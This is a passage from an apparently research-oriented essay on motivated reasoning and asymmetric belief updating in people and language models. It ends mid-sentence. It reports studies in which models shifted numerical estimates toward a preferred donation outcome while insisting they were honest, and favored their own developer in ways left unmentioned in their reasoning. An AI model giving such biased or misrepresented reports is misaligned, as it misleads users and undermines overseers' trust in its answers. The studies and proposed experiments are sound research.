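Westen and colleagues (2006), in *Neural bases of motivated reasoning*, scanned committed Democrats and Republicans during the 2004 US presidential campaign. According to Clark (2006), in *Westen*, an article from Emory University, each participant worked through 18 sets of slides. Six were about George W. Bush, six about his opponent John Kerry, and six about politically neutral men such as the actor Tom Hanks. Each set opened with a statement by the man, followed by evidence that his actions contradicted it. Molenberghs and Louis (2018), in *Insights From fMRI Studies Into Ingroup Bias*, give the example of a politician who promises to lower taxes and then doesn't. The participant rated how contradictory the man's words and actions were. Another slide then offered an excuse, for instance that the budget turned out to be too small for a tax cut,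 and the participant rated the contradiction again.

Partisans easily saw contradictions in the opposing candidate but tended to deny them in their own, while both parties gave the neutral men similar ratings. Partisans' prior opinions of the candidates could explain this pattern, but the wording of the slides can't, because the slides that threatened Democrats were the ones that suited Republicans.

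The brain results are harder to interpret. *Imaging the brain during the motivated reasoning of political bias* (2006), a summary of the study, lists five regions that were active during motivated reasoning in the 30 partisans. But Patterson and colleagues point out that one of the five, the posterior cingulate, responded to contradictions regardless of the party of the man who made them. The better evidence is that the medial prefrontal and anterior cingulate cortex were more active for contradictions by a partisan's own candidate than for those by the neutral men, with no such increase for the opposing candidate.

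### Forty liberals and the light bulb

Kaplan, Gimbel and Harris (2016), in *Neural correlates of maintaining one's political beliefs in the face of counterevidence*, also measured how much beliefs changed. They recruited 40 committed liberals who had rated their agreement with various statements from 1 to 7. From the statements each person had rated 6 or 7, they chose eight political ones, such as "Abortion should be legal," and eight non-political ones, such as "Thomas Edison invented the light bulb."

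Each participant in the scanner saw a statement for 10 seconds. After a pause of 4 to 6 seconds, they read five arguments against it, for 10 seconds each. The statement then returned, and they had 12 seconds to rate it again. Belief change, the difference between the old and new ratings, averaged 0.31 points for political statements and 1.28 for non-political ones.

Kaplan and colleagues subtracted brain activity during non-political challenges from activity during political ones to find the activity specific to political challenges. Political challenges produced more activity in the default mode network, which neuroscientists associate with thinking about oneself and turning attention inward, and less in the orbitofrontal and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. People who resisted changing their minds had more activity in the amygdala and part of the insula, which are both known to be involved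 in emotion (the correlations were about 0.36 and 0.35). However, neither region distinguished political challenges from non-political ones, and the correlations used belief change on the non-political statements only, because political beliefs had hardly moved. The evidence that emotion protects political beliefs therefore comes partly from people's resistance to changing their minds about non-political topics, such as Edison.

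Political and non-political statements differ in many ways besides how much people want them to be true. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have known more about the political topics and had counterarguments ready. Some challenges were also false. One said Russia had nearly twice as many active nuclear weapons as the United States, when Russia had fewer, so a well-informed reader would be right to discount it.

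Another weakness of the belief measure is that participants read challenges to every statement, so we don't know how much the ratings would have drifted without a challenge. Since the experimenters chose only statements with ratings of 6 or 7, and the cursor started in the middle of the scale, some ratings would probably have fallen anyway, with those for casually held opinions falling furthest.

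### From an active region to a state of mind

Westen saw activity in reward circuits after partisans had reached a biased conclusion, and compared it to what addicts get from a fix. In his words, partisans "twirl the cognitive kaleidoscope until they get the conclusions they want." This is a reverse inference, which concludes from activity in a region that a particular mental process took place. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, urges caution about such inferences, particularly when a region is not known to respond selectively to one process. *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* writes the inference as Bayes' theorem:

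P(process | activity) = P(activity | process) × P(process) / P(activity)

Suppose a region is active in 80% of tasks that make people feel threatened and in 40% of tasks that don't. If a researcher initially gives a 30% chance that a task is threatening, seeing activity in the region raises this only to 46%. If the region were active in just 5% of the other tasks, the chance would rise to 87%. The conclusion depends heavily on how often the region is active when people don't feel threatened, which researchers can't learn by scanning only people who do.

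Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the amygdala may signal threats to deeply held beliefs, but they also note that it helps people judge whether others are trustworthy. Someone who doubts a misleading claim about nuclear weapons could show the same amygdala activity without any motive to reject it.

The type of statement can also change which regions are active. Howlett and Paulus (2015), in *The Neural Basis of Testable and Non-Testable Beliefs*, scanned 14 adults as they judged factual claims, such as one about the popularity of hamsters, and claims that no observation could settle, such as one about the importance of love. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was more active for the factual claims, much as it was for Kaplan and colleagues' non-political challenges. But the type of statement can't fully explain Kaplan and colleagues' results, because the posterior cingulate was also more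 active for factual claims, whereas in their study it was more active for political challenges.

A missing difference is just as easy to misread. Westen saw no increase in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and concluded that "none of the circuits involved in conscious reasoning were particularly engaged." But people also have to reason about Tom Hanks's contradictions. If they reason equally hard about both men, subtracting one condition from the other removes that reasoning from the result.

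Volz and Hertwig (2016) recommend using reverse inference to discover hypotheses rather than to test them, unless researchers can quantify how reliable it is. Forward inference is a more modest alternative. *Brain Imaging, Forward Inference, and Theories of Reasoning* describes it as using different patterns of brain activity to choose between theories. If two tasks involve the same processes under one theory but different processes under another, different patterns favor the second theory. By this standard, Kaplan and colleagues have good evidence that people process political and non-political challenges differently, but the difference need not be one of motive.

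Researchers who study activations can make the same mistake. An experimenter could compute a vector from threatening and neutral texts, as one does for steering, and call it a "threat direction." That name would describe how the experimenter chose the texts, but the vector might equally well represent politics, hostility or the word "not." This is easy to check in a model. The experimenter can run thousands of other texts, such as harsh restaurant reviews and bad news about strangers, and count how often the direction is active when nothing threatens a favored conclusion. The name is wrong if the direction is often active on these texts. Otherwise it becomes more plausible, though it is still a hypothesis.

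### Crossing threat with strength

A better design varies two things at once, whether the evidence threatens a favored conclusion and whether it is strong or weak. To see what this gains, suppose that a text changes a model's log-odds by:

change = w × L + a

L is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, w is the evidence weight, and a covers anything in the text that pushes the answer up or down regardless of the evidence, such as its topic or tone. If T stands for threatening and N for neutral, then comparing two texts of equal strength gives:

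neutral change − threatening change = (w_N − w_T) × L + (a_N − a_T)

A difference could come from either term. But if the experimenter measures how much more the strong evidence moves the model than the weak evidence, separately for threatening and neutral texts, and subtracts one result from the other, the a terms cancel:

interaction = (w_N − w_T) × (L_strong − L_weak)

This quantity is called an interaction because it measures whether the effect of one factor depends on the other. It is zero unless the threat changes the effect of evidence strength.

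Brain-imaging researchers have used interactions too. Molenberghs and Louis describe an experiment in which strong supporters of a political party read inspirational and uninspirational statements attributed to leaders of their own party or another. In several regions that help process meaning, inspirational statements produced more activity when attributed to the supporters' own leaders, and uninspirational statements produced more when attributed to the other party's. Both sets of leaders were given the same statements, so the wording alone could not have produced the reversal.

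The interaction can be positive or negative. If a wish makes a model discount all unwelcome evidence, strong evidence loses more of its effect than weak evidence, and the interaction is positive. If the wish instead makes the model examine unwelcome evidence more closely, the model might reject weak evidence but accept strong evidence in full, making the interaction negative. The experimenter should predict the direction in advance.

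### Four prompts about a rock

The example below is a proposal. It needs a motive, and Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) provide a promising one in *Value Leakage*. They asked models for accurate estimates of quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet with a friend, under which a donation would go to a good cause if the estimate was above some threshold and to a bad cause if it was below, or the reverse. Most models gave different estimates depending on which side of the threshold was good. In one case, the good cause would win if the estimate was below 40 million, and Claude Opus 4.6 moved from 54 million to 36 million while repeatedly stating that it was being honest.

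In that experiment, the donation depended on the model's own answer, so the model had a reason to misreport. The proposed version makes the donation depend on the facts instead. Every prompt begins by explaining that half of all rock samples from a certain quarry contain quartz. It then says that the user will donate to a malaria charity if a laboratory later confirms that a particular sample contains quartz. Finally, it reports that a detector found no quartz in sample K. The prompts differ only in which sample the donation depends on and in how accurate the detector is:

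| | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening | Donation depends on sample K; the detector reports "no quartz" for 90% of samples without quartz and 10% of samples with it | Donation depends on sample K; the figures are 60% and 40% |
| Neutral | Donation depends on sample M; the figures are 90% and 10% | Donation depends on sample M; the figures are 60% and 40% |

The model must estimate the probability that sample K contains quartz. The threatening and neutral prompts differ by a single letter, so their topic and tone are the same. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) provides a precedent for such close matching, with persona prompts that differ by one token.

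A Bayesian who starts at 50% should end at 10% after the strong evidence and at 40% after the weak evidence, wherever the donation goes. If a model does this in the neutral prompts, its answers to the threatening prompts could follow several patterns:

| Effect of the threat | After strong evidence | After weak evidence | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 40% | 0 |
| Adds 0.5 to the log-odds | 15% | 52% | 0 |
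| Reduces the evidence weight to 0.6 | 21% | 44% | 0.72 |
| Leads the model to dismiss weak evidence only | 10% | 50% | −0.41 |

If a wish adds a constant amount to the log-odds, it produces no interaction, so this design cannot distinguish its effect from an effect of wording. With prompts this closely matched, a constant shift would still be worth investigating.

The experimenter should record the model's belief before and after the detector's report, asking each question in a separate copy of the conversation. In further copies, the model would rate the quality of the evidence from 1 to 7. If the model writes a chain of thought, someone who can't see which sample the donation depends on should count the objections it raises to the detector. If the model gives the evidence less weight but rates it equally good and raises no extra objections, it would not be building the kind of case Kunda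 describes.

The last measurement is the activations just before the verdict, where the interaction is:

h(threatening, strong) − h(threatening, weak) − h(neutral, strong) + h(neutral, weak)

A feature that responds only to which sample the donation depends on, or only to the detector's accuracy, cancels out. But a model's layers don't simply add their inputs, so two irrelevant details can also produce an interaction. To control for this, a second set of four prompts would replace the donation with a remark that the user owns a photograph of sample K or sample M. Only an interaction larger than the control's deserves attention. The experimenter should also save the activations at the end of the detector's report, because activations just before the verdict will differ whenever the answers do.

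If the prompt states the detector's accuracy, a capable model may just do the arithmetic, which leaves little room for a wish to affect its answer. A second set of scenarios could describe the evidence in words, with a laboratory analysis as the strong version and a quick look by a student as the weak one. The likelihood ratios would then be unknown, but the experimenter could still divide the difference between the strong and weak versions in the threatening prompts by the same difference in the neutral prompts. In the third row of the table above, this ratio is 0.6.

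### Evidence against a model's earlier answer

Experimenters can threaten a model with evidence against something it has already said. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports a behavioral experiment close to the two-by-two design. The researchers asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then presented advice from a fictional second model that agreed, disagreed or gave no answer, and stated the adviser's accuracy, from 50% (chance) to 100%. In half the conditions the model could see its first answer, and in the rest "xx" replaced it. The main model was Gemma 3 12B, which answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 conditions.

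Hiding the model's first answer keeps the prior fixed, because the model knows the same things about the city either way. When the advice disagreed with its first answer, Gemma changed that answer 85% of the time if it was hidden but 39% if it was visible. GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to answers they could see.

The interaction suggests that this is not defensiveness, despite the resemblance. More accurate advice made Gemma more likely to change its answer, about equally so whether its answer was visible (a coefficient of 11.1) or hidden (12.1), and the difference was not statistically significant. In the terms above, seeing its own answer changed a and left w roughly the same. Gemma also gave opposing advice too much weight. Its confidence moved 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule requires when the answer was hidden, and still 2.0 times as far when the answer was visible, after correcting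 for the confidence Gemma gained from seeing it. A Bayesian would have ignored an adviser that was no better than chance, but when Gemma's initial confidence was below 77%, it changed its hidden answer more than half the time after advice from one.

Kumaran and colleagues tested some simpler explanations for the attachment to visible answers. On an easy task, Gemma usually corrected a wrong answer that they had inserted as its own, so it was not just copying. The attachment disappeared when they attributed the first answer to another model of similar size. They conclude that a drive for self-consistency is responsible. But a habit of keeping to earlier statements in a conversation would have the same effect without motivated reasoning.

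### Evidence against an assigned identity

Evidence can also threaten an identity that the prompt assigns, as the gun-control table did for the political personas in Dash and colleagues' experiment. The difficulty is that the assigned identity also comes with prior beliefs.

Pate and colleagues repeated a study that varied motivation and argument strength without assigning an identity. In the original, people read strong or weak arguments about oil drilling or an immigration bill and learned whether the parties were polarized on the issue. People followed their party only when they read that the parties were polarized. In an expanded version with ten models, seven answered often enough, and six of those gave argument ratings that correlated significantly with people's ratings. Only Qwen2.5-7B's opinions correlated significantly and positively with people's opinions (0.31). These correlations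 pool all the conditions, so they don't isolate the interaction between motivation and argument strength.

Refusals can bias the comparisons in a two-by-two experiment. In the energy study, three models' refusal rates varied with the motivational cue. If a threat makes a model refuse the hardest questions, the remaining answers are no longer comparable across conditions. Reading the probabilities from the logits avoids some of this problem.

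### Evidence against a model's developer

A company's reputation is more natural for a model to defend. In word-association tasks, *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models overwhelmingly paired positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives rather than those of competitors. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) used negative news stories, which are closer to evidence. Their preregistered experiment had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 such stories about those companies, using 25 different prompts, and they scored how favorable each response was.

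Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more favorable about their own company's controversies than about others'. There was no evidence of this for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. The effect was 0.15 for xAI, on a scale where 1 would mean entirely favorable responses about its own company and entirely unfavorable ones about the rest. In one response, xAI's model Grok discussed a report that it had consulted Elon Musk's posts before answering a question about Israel and Gaza. It told the user that no changes were needed and praised xAI's transparency. However, favorable language doesn't establish what a model believes, because a model could rate a scandal as fully proven and still describe it gently.

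Betley and colleagues asked for probabilities instead. In one task, a user considering investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their developer, than when it was OpenAI. In another, the user showed the model a tweet that criticized language models and tagged an AI company, then asked how likely it was that any company would reach artificial general intelligence using language models. Claude models again favored their own company, and this bias mostly went unmentioned in their summarized reasoning. GPT models showed no bias on either question, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google.

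These questions control for differences in prior beliefs unusually well. A model may know more about its own developer, which could justify a different response to a scandal, but the company a user wants to invest in is almost no evidence about whether the whole industry is in a bubble. It remains unclear whether the model's belief changes or only its report, since reporting a low probability of a bubble also encourages the user to invest. Betley and colleagues did not test each company with both strong and weak evidence. The tweet could easily be adapted to do this, with a strong or a weak argument addressed to the model's own developer or to a competitor.

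Outside researchers would also need access to the activations. DeepSeek is the most practical choice among the four companies whose models favored their own maker in Finke and Casper's experiment, because it releases the weights of its main models.

### Evidence against a model's competence

None of these experiments threatens a model's view of its own ability, and all of them measure answers, output probabilities or written text rather than activations. A threat to competence would be awkward to study, because a model that learns it is bad at geography should become less confident about geography. The experimenter could avoid this problem by asking the model to judge the quality of the criticism. The model would read an audit that reports a poor score for either itself or another model of similar size and ability, based on either a large, careful test or a small, careless one. It would then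 judge how likely a repeat of the test is to give a similar score. If the model cared about its competence, the quality of the audit should affect its judgment differently when the audit is about itself. But it is as uncertain whether any model cares about its competence as whether it has a self-image, so a null result would be weak evidence about how a model treats evidence against things it does prefer.

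## Good news and bad news: measuring asymmetric updating

An experimenter can compare welcome and unwelcome evidence about the same question, instead of comparing threatening evidence with neutral evidence. Asymmetric updating means changing a belief more in response to good news than to equally strong bad news, or the reverse. Psychologists often test for it with a task that the neuroscientist Tali Sharot and her colleagues introduced, but psychologists have argued for about a decade over what the task measures.

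In *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011) asked 19 people how likely they were to experience each of 80 unpleasant events, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease. After each estimate, participants saw how often the event happens to people in similar circumstances. In a second session, they estimated all 80 risks again. Sharot and colleagues illustrate the task with two estimates of cancer risk:

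| | First estimate | Average shown | Second estimate | Estimation error | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good news | 40% | 30% | 31% | 10 points | 9 points |
| Bad news | 10% | 30% | 14% | 20 points | 4 points |

The estimation error is the distance between the first estimate and the average. The update is how far the second estimate moves toward that average. The simplest measure of bias is the mean update after good news minus the mean update after bad news, and it was positive for 15 of the 19 participants.

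Larger errors call for larger updates, so Sharot and colleagues also calculated how steeply each person's updates rose with their errors. The average slope was 0.72 for good news and 0.33 for bad news, and all 19 participants had a steeper slope for good news. They remembered both kinds of news equally well. On half the trials they estimated the chance of avoiding the event, so a general preference for lower numbers could not explain the result. (Sharot's group later tried to change the asymmetry by stimulating the brain, which a later section compares with steering.)

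### How an unbiased person could look optimistic

Shah, Harris and colleagues argue in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* (2016) that the asymmetry is a statistical artifact. They ran five experiments and found no evidence of optimistic updating. Some of them had made an earlier version of the argument in *Autism, optimism and positive events* (2013).

One problem is deciding which news is good. Suppose a woman in a quiet village thinks the average person has a 40% chance of being robbed and that her own chance is 10%. She learns that the average is 30%. This is good news, and by Bayes' rule she should lower her estimate to about 7%. But the original scoring compares the 30% with her 10%, so it counts the news as bad and her lower estimate as a move in the wrong direction. Enough cases like this would make people appear to resist bad news.

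Asking participants to guess the average person's risk as well as their own solves this problem. Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, point to two studies that did so and still found the asymmetry. One was their own *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias* (2014), which reported that people also updated asymmetrically about the average person's risk. Prior beliefs could explain that asymmetry, but the one about people's own risk remained.

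Sorting the news correctly isn't enough, because people also differ in how they think they compare with the average person. Suppose two people learn that the average risk of some event is 30%. One had guessed 40%, so the news is good, and the other had guessed 20%, so it is bad. If they update by Bayes' rule, their own risk estimates should change as follows:

| How they see their own odds | Guessed 40% (good news) | Guessed 20% (bad news) |
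|---|---|---|
| Half the average | 25.0% to 17.6%, a 7.4-point update | 11.1% to 17.6%, a 6.5-point update |
| Equal to the average | 40% to 30%, a 10-point update | 20% to 30%, a 10-point update |
| Double the average | 57.1% to 46.2%, an 11.0-point update | 33.3% to 46.2%, a 12.8-point update |

People who consider themselves safer than average will look optimistic here, and people who consider themselves more at risk will look pessimistic, even though neither group is influenced by what it wants to be true. Shah and colleagues simulated 52 Bayesian agents, most with below-average estimates of their own risk, and the agents appeared optimistic.

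Garrett and Sharot reply that real participants are different. In their data, the ratio of a person's own odds to the average person's odds averaged 1.12, which was not significantly different from 1. But a mean of ratios can be misleading, because ratios of 4 and 1/4 cancel out, yet their mean is about 2.1. A sample can therefore have a mean above 1 even if most of its members think they are safer than average.

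The two sides also disagree about pleasant events. If people are optimists, they should respond more when they learn that a pleasant event is more likely than they thought than when they learn it is less likely. Shah and colleagues found the opposite. Garrett and Sharot attribute this to the choice of events, which included near certainties such as receiving a present, and to most of the averages being low. They simulated participants who made a random first estimate and then moved a random part of the way toward the average. With Shah and colleagues' averages, these simulated participants always looked optimistic about unpleasant events and pessimistic about pleasant ones.

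This simulation explains away the result for pleasant events, but it also supports much of the original criticism. When most of the averages are low, random updating alone produces apparent optimism about unpleasant events unless the analysis adjusts for the size of the errors.

Garrett and Sharot then ran a new study on 142 people, using everyday events with averages centered on 50%. For unpleasant events, participants updated by a mean of 10.7 points after good news and 6.6 after bad news. For pleasant events, they updated by 8.7 and 7.8 points. Both differences were statistically significant after adjusting for the size of the errors, but *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?* mentions another study that found the bias only for unpleasant events.

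### Comparing people with Bayes' rule

Kuzmanovic and Rigoux (2017), in *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, calculated how far each participant should have moved. On every trial, their 27 participants guessed the average risk, estimated their own, saw the supposed true average and estimated their own risk again. All the earlier numbers stayed on the screen, so memory played no part. With odds defined as p/(1−p), the Bayesian estimate comes from:

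ratio = odds(own risk) / odds(guessed average)

odds(own risk, after) = ratio × odds(average shown)

The mean updates, in percentage points, were:

| | Actual update | Bayesian update | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good news | 7.5 | 11.0 | 3.5 |
| Bad news | 6.5 | 12.0 | 5.5 |

Participants updated too little on both good and bad news, but the shortfall was larger for bad news. In the best-fitting model, people made about 61% of the update that Bayes' rule requires, with a further adjustment in favor of good news. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* also reports widespread under-updating, which psychologists call conservatism.

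This is better evidence of a real asymmetry than the original experiment, because it takes each person's prior beliefs into account. But Kuzmanovic and Rigoux invented the averages to balance the size of the errors, and 60% of participants said some of the averages looked odd. The averages that served as bad news had a mean of 59%, compared with 34% for good news. If people find it harder to believe that most of the population will suffer a given misfortune, they could reasonably give the bad news less weight.

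### Neutral events and a disputed replication

If wishes cause the asymmetry, it should disappear for events that nobody cares about. Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Optimism where there is none*, using three preregistered studies with 300 participants in total. They found what looked like biased updating about neutral events, but the results varied between samples and methods of analysis in ways they could not interpret.

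Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, dispute this. They point out that Burton and colleagues used averages centered on about 30% on a scale from 0 to 100%, which leaves more room to move down than up. They also object that Burton and colleagues pooled only three of their four experiments. When Garrett and Sharot pooled all four, one of the four additional measures showed a significant bias. The other three had p-values of 0.06 or 0.07, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

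They then tested 100 new participants on 39 events, such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks, using averages between 10% and 70%. Participants updated by about the same amount whether they learned that a neutral event was more likely or less likely than they had thought. This was a failed replication, but it came from researchers whose own findings were being challenged, and they did not preregister the study.

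Other analyses of the same data also gave conflicting results. People made 0.67 of the Bayesian update when they learned that an event was more likely, and 0.46 when they learned that it was less likely. A measure based on the difference from the Bayesian update showed the opposite asymmetry, and both results were statistically significant. The experiment therefore removed the asymmetry from the simplest measure but supported Burton and colleagues' complaint that the answer depends on the analysis. An experiment on language models should likewise include outcomes that don't matter, and its designers should choose the main measure in advance.

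### Why percentage points are the wrong unit

Even a perfect measure of prior beliefs would leave a problem with percentage points. Suppose someone thinks a claim has a 10% chance of being true, so the odds are 1/9. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 doubles the odds to 2/9, and evidence with a ratio of 1/2 halves them to 1/18:

| Likelihood ratio | Probability after | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
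|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.2% | +8.2 | +0.69 |
| 1/2 | 5.3% | −4.7 | −0.69 |

The two pieces of evidence are equally strong, but one moves the probability almost twice as many points as the other. This looks like optimism if the claim is that the person will win a prize, and like pessimism if the claim is that they will fall ill. The pattern reverses from a starting point of 90%, and the two changes are equal in points only at 50%.

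Economists usually avoid this problem by working in log-odds. David Grether introduced the basic regression in 1980, and a version with separate weights for good and bad news is:

log-odds(after) = δ × log-odds(before) + β_good × G + β_bad × B + error

G is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio when the news is good, and zero otherwise. B is the same for bad news. For a Bayesian, the weights δ, β_good and β_bad all equal 1. If δ is below 1, the person neglects the prior. If both β weights are below 1, the person underreacts to evidence in general. Updating is asymmetric only if β_good and β_bad differ.

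For example, suppose someone who starts at 10% goes up to 16% after the first piece of evidence and down to 6% after the second. The changes look asymmetric in percentage points (6 and 4) but are nearly equal in log-odds (0.54 and 0.55). The log-odds changes correspond to evidence weights of 0.78 and 0.80, so this person underreacts about equally to both pieces of evidence.

The regression requires evidence of known strength, so economists often use artificial tasks. In *Belief Bias Identification*, Gonzalez-Fernandez (2026) had people guess the percentage of red balls in an urn after seeing some draws from it. They reported a distribution of beliefs rather than a single number, which let him estimate several biases at once. More participants seemed to have a preference-based bias when the model included few biases, and fewer did when he allowed for the hot-hand fallacy, in which people read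 too much into a streak. Someone who overreacts to streaks will appear to favor good news if the good news arrives in a row.

### Adapting the task for a model

A version of Sharot's task that gives a language model a motive is still a proposal. The original questions, about a person's risk of events such as robbery or cancer, won't work because these events can't happen to a model and their average rates are probably in its training data. The experimenter would need invented cases and a reason for the model to prefer one outcome, such as a donation that depends on the facts or a preference created by training.

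The simplest way to measure a model's belief is to ask for a percentage, but models tend to give round numbers. This matters near the ends of the scale, where going from 1% to 2% changes the log-odds by 0.70, about as much as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 should. Reading the probabilities of possible answers from the logits is more precise. *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) compared the probabilities of the digits 1 to 7 on a seven-point scale, so it could detect a shift even when the most likely answer stayed the same.

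The third option is a probe, calibrated separately in each condition as described earlier. To measure the size of an update, the experimenter must also know how much the probe's score changes with evidence of a given strength. They could measure this by giving the model neutral claims and evidence with known likelihood ratios. Suppose a ratio of 2 moves the score by 0.05 and a ratio of 4 moves it by 0.10. If unwelcome evidence moves it by 0.08, the model responded as it would to neutral evidence with a ratio of about 3. This shows how much weight the model gave the unwelcome evidence relative to neutral evidence, which is enough to compare good and bad news. If the score barely changes near the top or bottom of its range, the experimenter should avoid those regions.

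Each question should have its own context, because a model's previous answer can affect the next one. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026), Qwen3-8B assessed intensive-care patients at several points in their stay. Its risk estimates averaged 9.5 points higher when it could see its previous assessment than when it saw only the patient's current data.

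Fresh contexts also help with random variation. If a first estimate happens to be too high, the experimenter may classify the average as good news, and the next estimate will probably fall even if the model learned nothing. The experimenter can avoid this by using one set of answers to classify the news and a separate set to measure the update.

### Stronger reactions to worsening patients

Zeng and Zhang's main experiment shows how hard it is to interpret an asymmetry in a model. They had the model estimate the risk that a patient would need a mechanical ventilator within 24 hours. They then held its earlier assessment fixed and added measurements, at three strengths, that showed the patient's breathing getting worse or better. They did this for 4,545 pairs of successive assessments.

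To allow for the limits of the scale, they divided each increase by the distance to 100% and each decrease by the distance to 0%. They call this available distance headroom. The last column below gives the corrected response to worsening minus the corrected response to improvement:

| Strength of the evidence | Worsening | Improvement | Asymmetry after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | +16.4 points | −11.7 points | −0.030 |
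| Moderate | +30.9 points | −18.7 points | 0.061 |
| Strong | +45.2 points | −25.6 points | 0.158 |

Adding neutral text produced no change, so the model was not just reacting to extra text. After correction, it still responded more to worsening than to improvement when the evidence was moderate or strong.

Correcting for headroom gives different results from using log-odds. In the example that started at 10%, the Bayesian rises by 8.2 of the 90 points available, or 9%, and falls by 4.7 of the 10 points available, or 47%. The correction therefore makes an unbiased Bayesian look far more responsive to evidence against the claim than to evidence for it. When the starting belief is above 50%, the effect is reversed.

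The result for patients with the lowest earlier estimates is therefore the most convincing. Their asymmetry was 0.324, the largest of any group, even though the correction made a stronger response to worsening harder to find if their estimates were below 50%. For patients with the highest estimates, the asymmetry was 0.067, which the correction alone might have produced.

Even so, the model may have been right to respond more to worsening than to improvement. Zeng and Zhang matched the size of the changes in the measurements, but a fall in a patient's oxygen level may be stronger evidence for needing a ventilator than an equal rise is against it. Without likelihood ratios, we can't tell how much a Bayesian would have updated in each case.

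When the earlier risk estimate given to the model was raised from 10% to 90%, its new estimate rose by 26 points. In log-odds, the prior rose by 4.4 and the new estimate by about 1.1 if the answers centered on 50%, so δ would be roughly a quarter. A low δ could be reasonable here because the earlier assessment and the current data share some information.

### Sixteen models and an ambiguous score

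Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, looked for a standing bias in models' probabilities rather than in their updates. They asked 16 models about 60 scenarios, such as whether someone would pass an exam. In separate questions, each model estimated the probability of the good outcome and the probability of the bad one. The score was:

skew = P(good outcome) − (100 − P(bad outcome))

Cho and Koshiyama interpret positive scores as optimism and negative scores as pessimism. Fourteen models scored between 4.2 and 16.6 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored −5.1 and −7.7. When a scenario stated the probability, the models repeated it and the skew was zero.

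The formula simplifies to P(good) + P(bad) − 100, which is a problem for this interpretation because swapping the two probabilities doesn't change the score. A model that gives success a 45% chance and failure a 75% chance scores +20, the same as one that gives success 75% and failure 45%. A model that always gives success 90% and failure 10% scores zero, even if its confidence is unjustified. A positive score means that the two probabilities add up to more than 100%, which could happen if a model overestimates the probability of whatever it is asked about.

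Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, lowered the score in all five before-and-after pairs of Qwen models and raised it in all four pairs of Llama models. It can therefore change a model's probability judgments in either direction without anyone intending to give the model a preference about the outcome.

Cho and Koshiyama also measured something closer to an update by adding one encouraging or discouraging sentence to a scenario, for instance that a company's founder had ten years of experience in the industry or had never run a startup. In GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet, encouraging sentences raised the estimates by 13 to 15 points and discouraging ones lowered them by 7 to 10. But the sentences may not be equally strong evidence. If a model's estimate already reflects an assumption that most founders have never run a startup, adding that this one hasn't should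 hardly change it.

### Moral judgments that move only so far

Wang and Koch measured how far eight models moved toward an opposing view on 78 moral dilemmas. They showed each model its earlier answer and a persuasive argument for another position on a seven-point scale. Models moved 30 to 50% of the way to positions one or two steps from their earlier answer, but only 7 to 24% of the way to positions four or more steps away. The drop was statistically significant in five of the eight models.

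This asymmetry depends on distance, not on whether the view is good or bad news. It could still distort the results of an update task, because Sharot and colleagues calculated their slopes on the assumption that updates grow in proportion to errors. If bad news tends to be further from a model's first estimate than good news does, a model that resists all distant views will appear to resist bad news. Answers at the ends of the scale are another problem, because a model that starts at 7 can only move down. GPT-5.4's most likely answer was at one end for 63% of the dilemmas.

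The pattern may be specific to moral questions. It mostly disappeared when Wang and Koch tried factual questions with four of the models, and Qwen-3.7-Max did not move toward wrong answers at any distance. An experimenter should therefore present good and bad news at the same distance and use the same kind of question for both.

### An older experiment with slot machines

The clearest good-news effect in a language model comes from history. In *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) had Claude v1.3, a model that is now very old, choose between pairs of slot machines 96 times. Each machine paid either 50 cents or nothing. They then fitted a standard learning rule to its choices:

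new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

The estimated learning rate α was 0.87 for rewards that were better than expected and 0.10 for rewards that were worse. If the model's expected reward from a machine were 25 cents, a win would raise it to about 47 cents, while a loss would lower it only to 22.5 cents.

Two variations suggest that the model learned more from results that made its own choice look right, rather than from good news in general. When the prompt also revealed what the other machine would have paid, the model learned more from that machine's losses than from its wins. The asymmetry disappeared when the prompt said that someone else had played the machine.

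Asymmetric learning may simply be a good strategy for choosing between uncertain options, rather than a sign of wishing to have chosen well. Schubert and colleagues found the same three patterns in artificial agents that they had trained only to earn rewards in tasks of this kind. The learning rates also come from choices rather than stated beliefs, so a habit of repeating the previous choice would look much like a failure to learn from losses.

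### Reversing which outcome is welcome

A model can update asymmetrically for many reasons besides a motive. A model trained to avoid missing medical emergencies may have learned to react strongly to signs of danger. Its training text may also describe patients who get worse in more detail than patients who recover. Either could produce an asymmetry even if the model had no preference about the outcome, so the experimenter needs to change the preference and keep everything else the same.

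Studies of pleasant and unpleasant events isolate desirability only partly, because being promoted differs from being robbed in many other ways. An experiment on a language model could reverse the desirability of a single outcome. In the earlier example about rock samples, the user would donate to charity in some contexts only if the sample contains quartz, and in others only if it doesn't. The detector is correct for two thirds of samples of each type, so a report of "quartz" has a likelihood ratio of 2 and a report of "no quartz" has a ratio of 1/2.

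This experiment is also a proposal. Suppose it gave these evidence weights:

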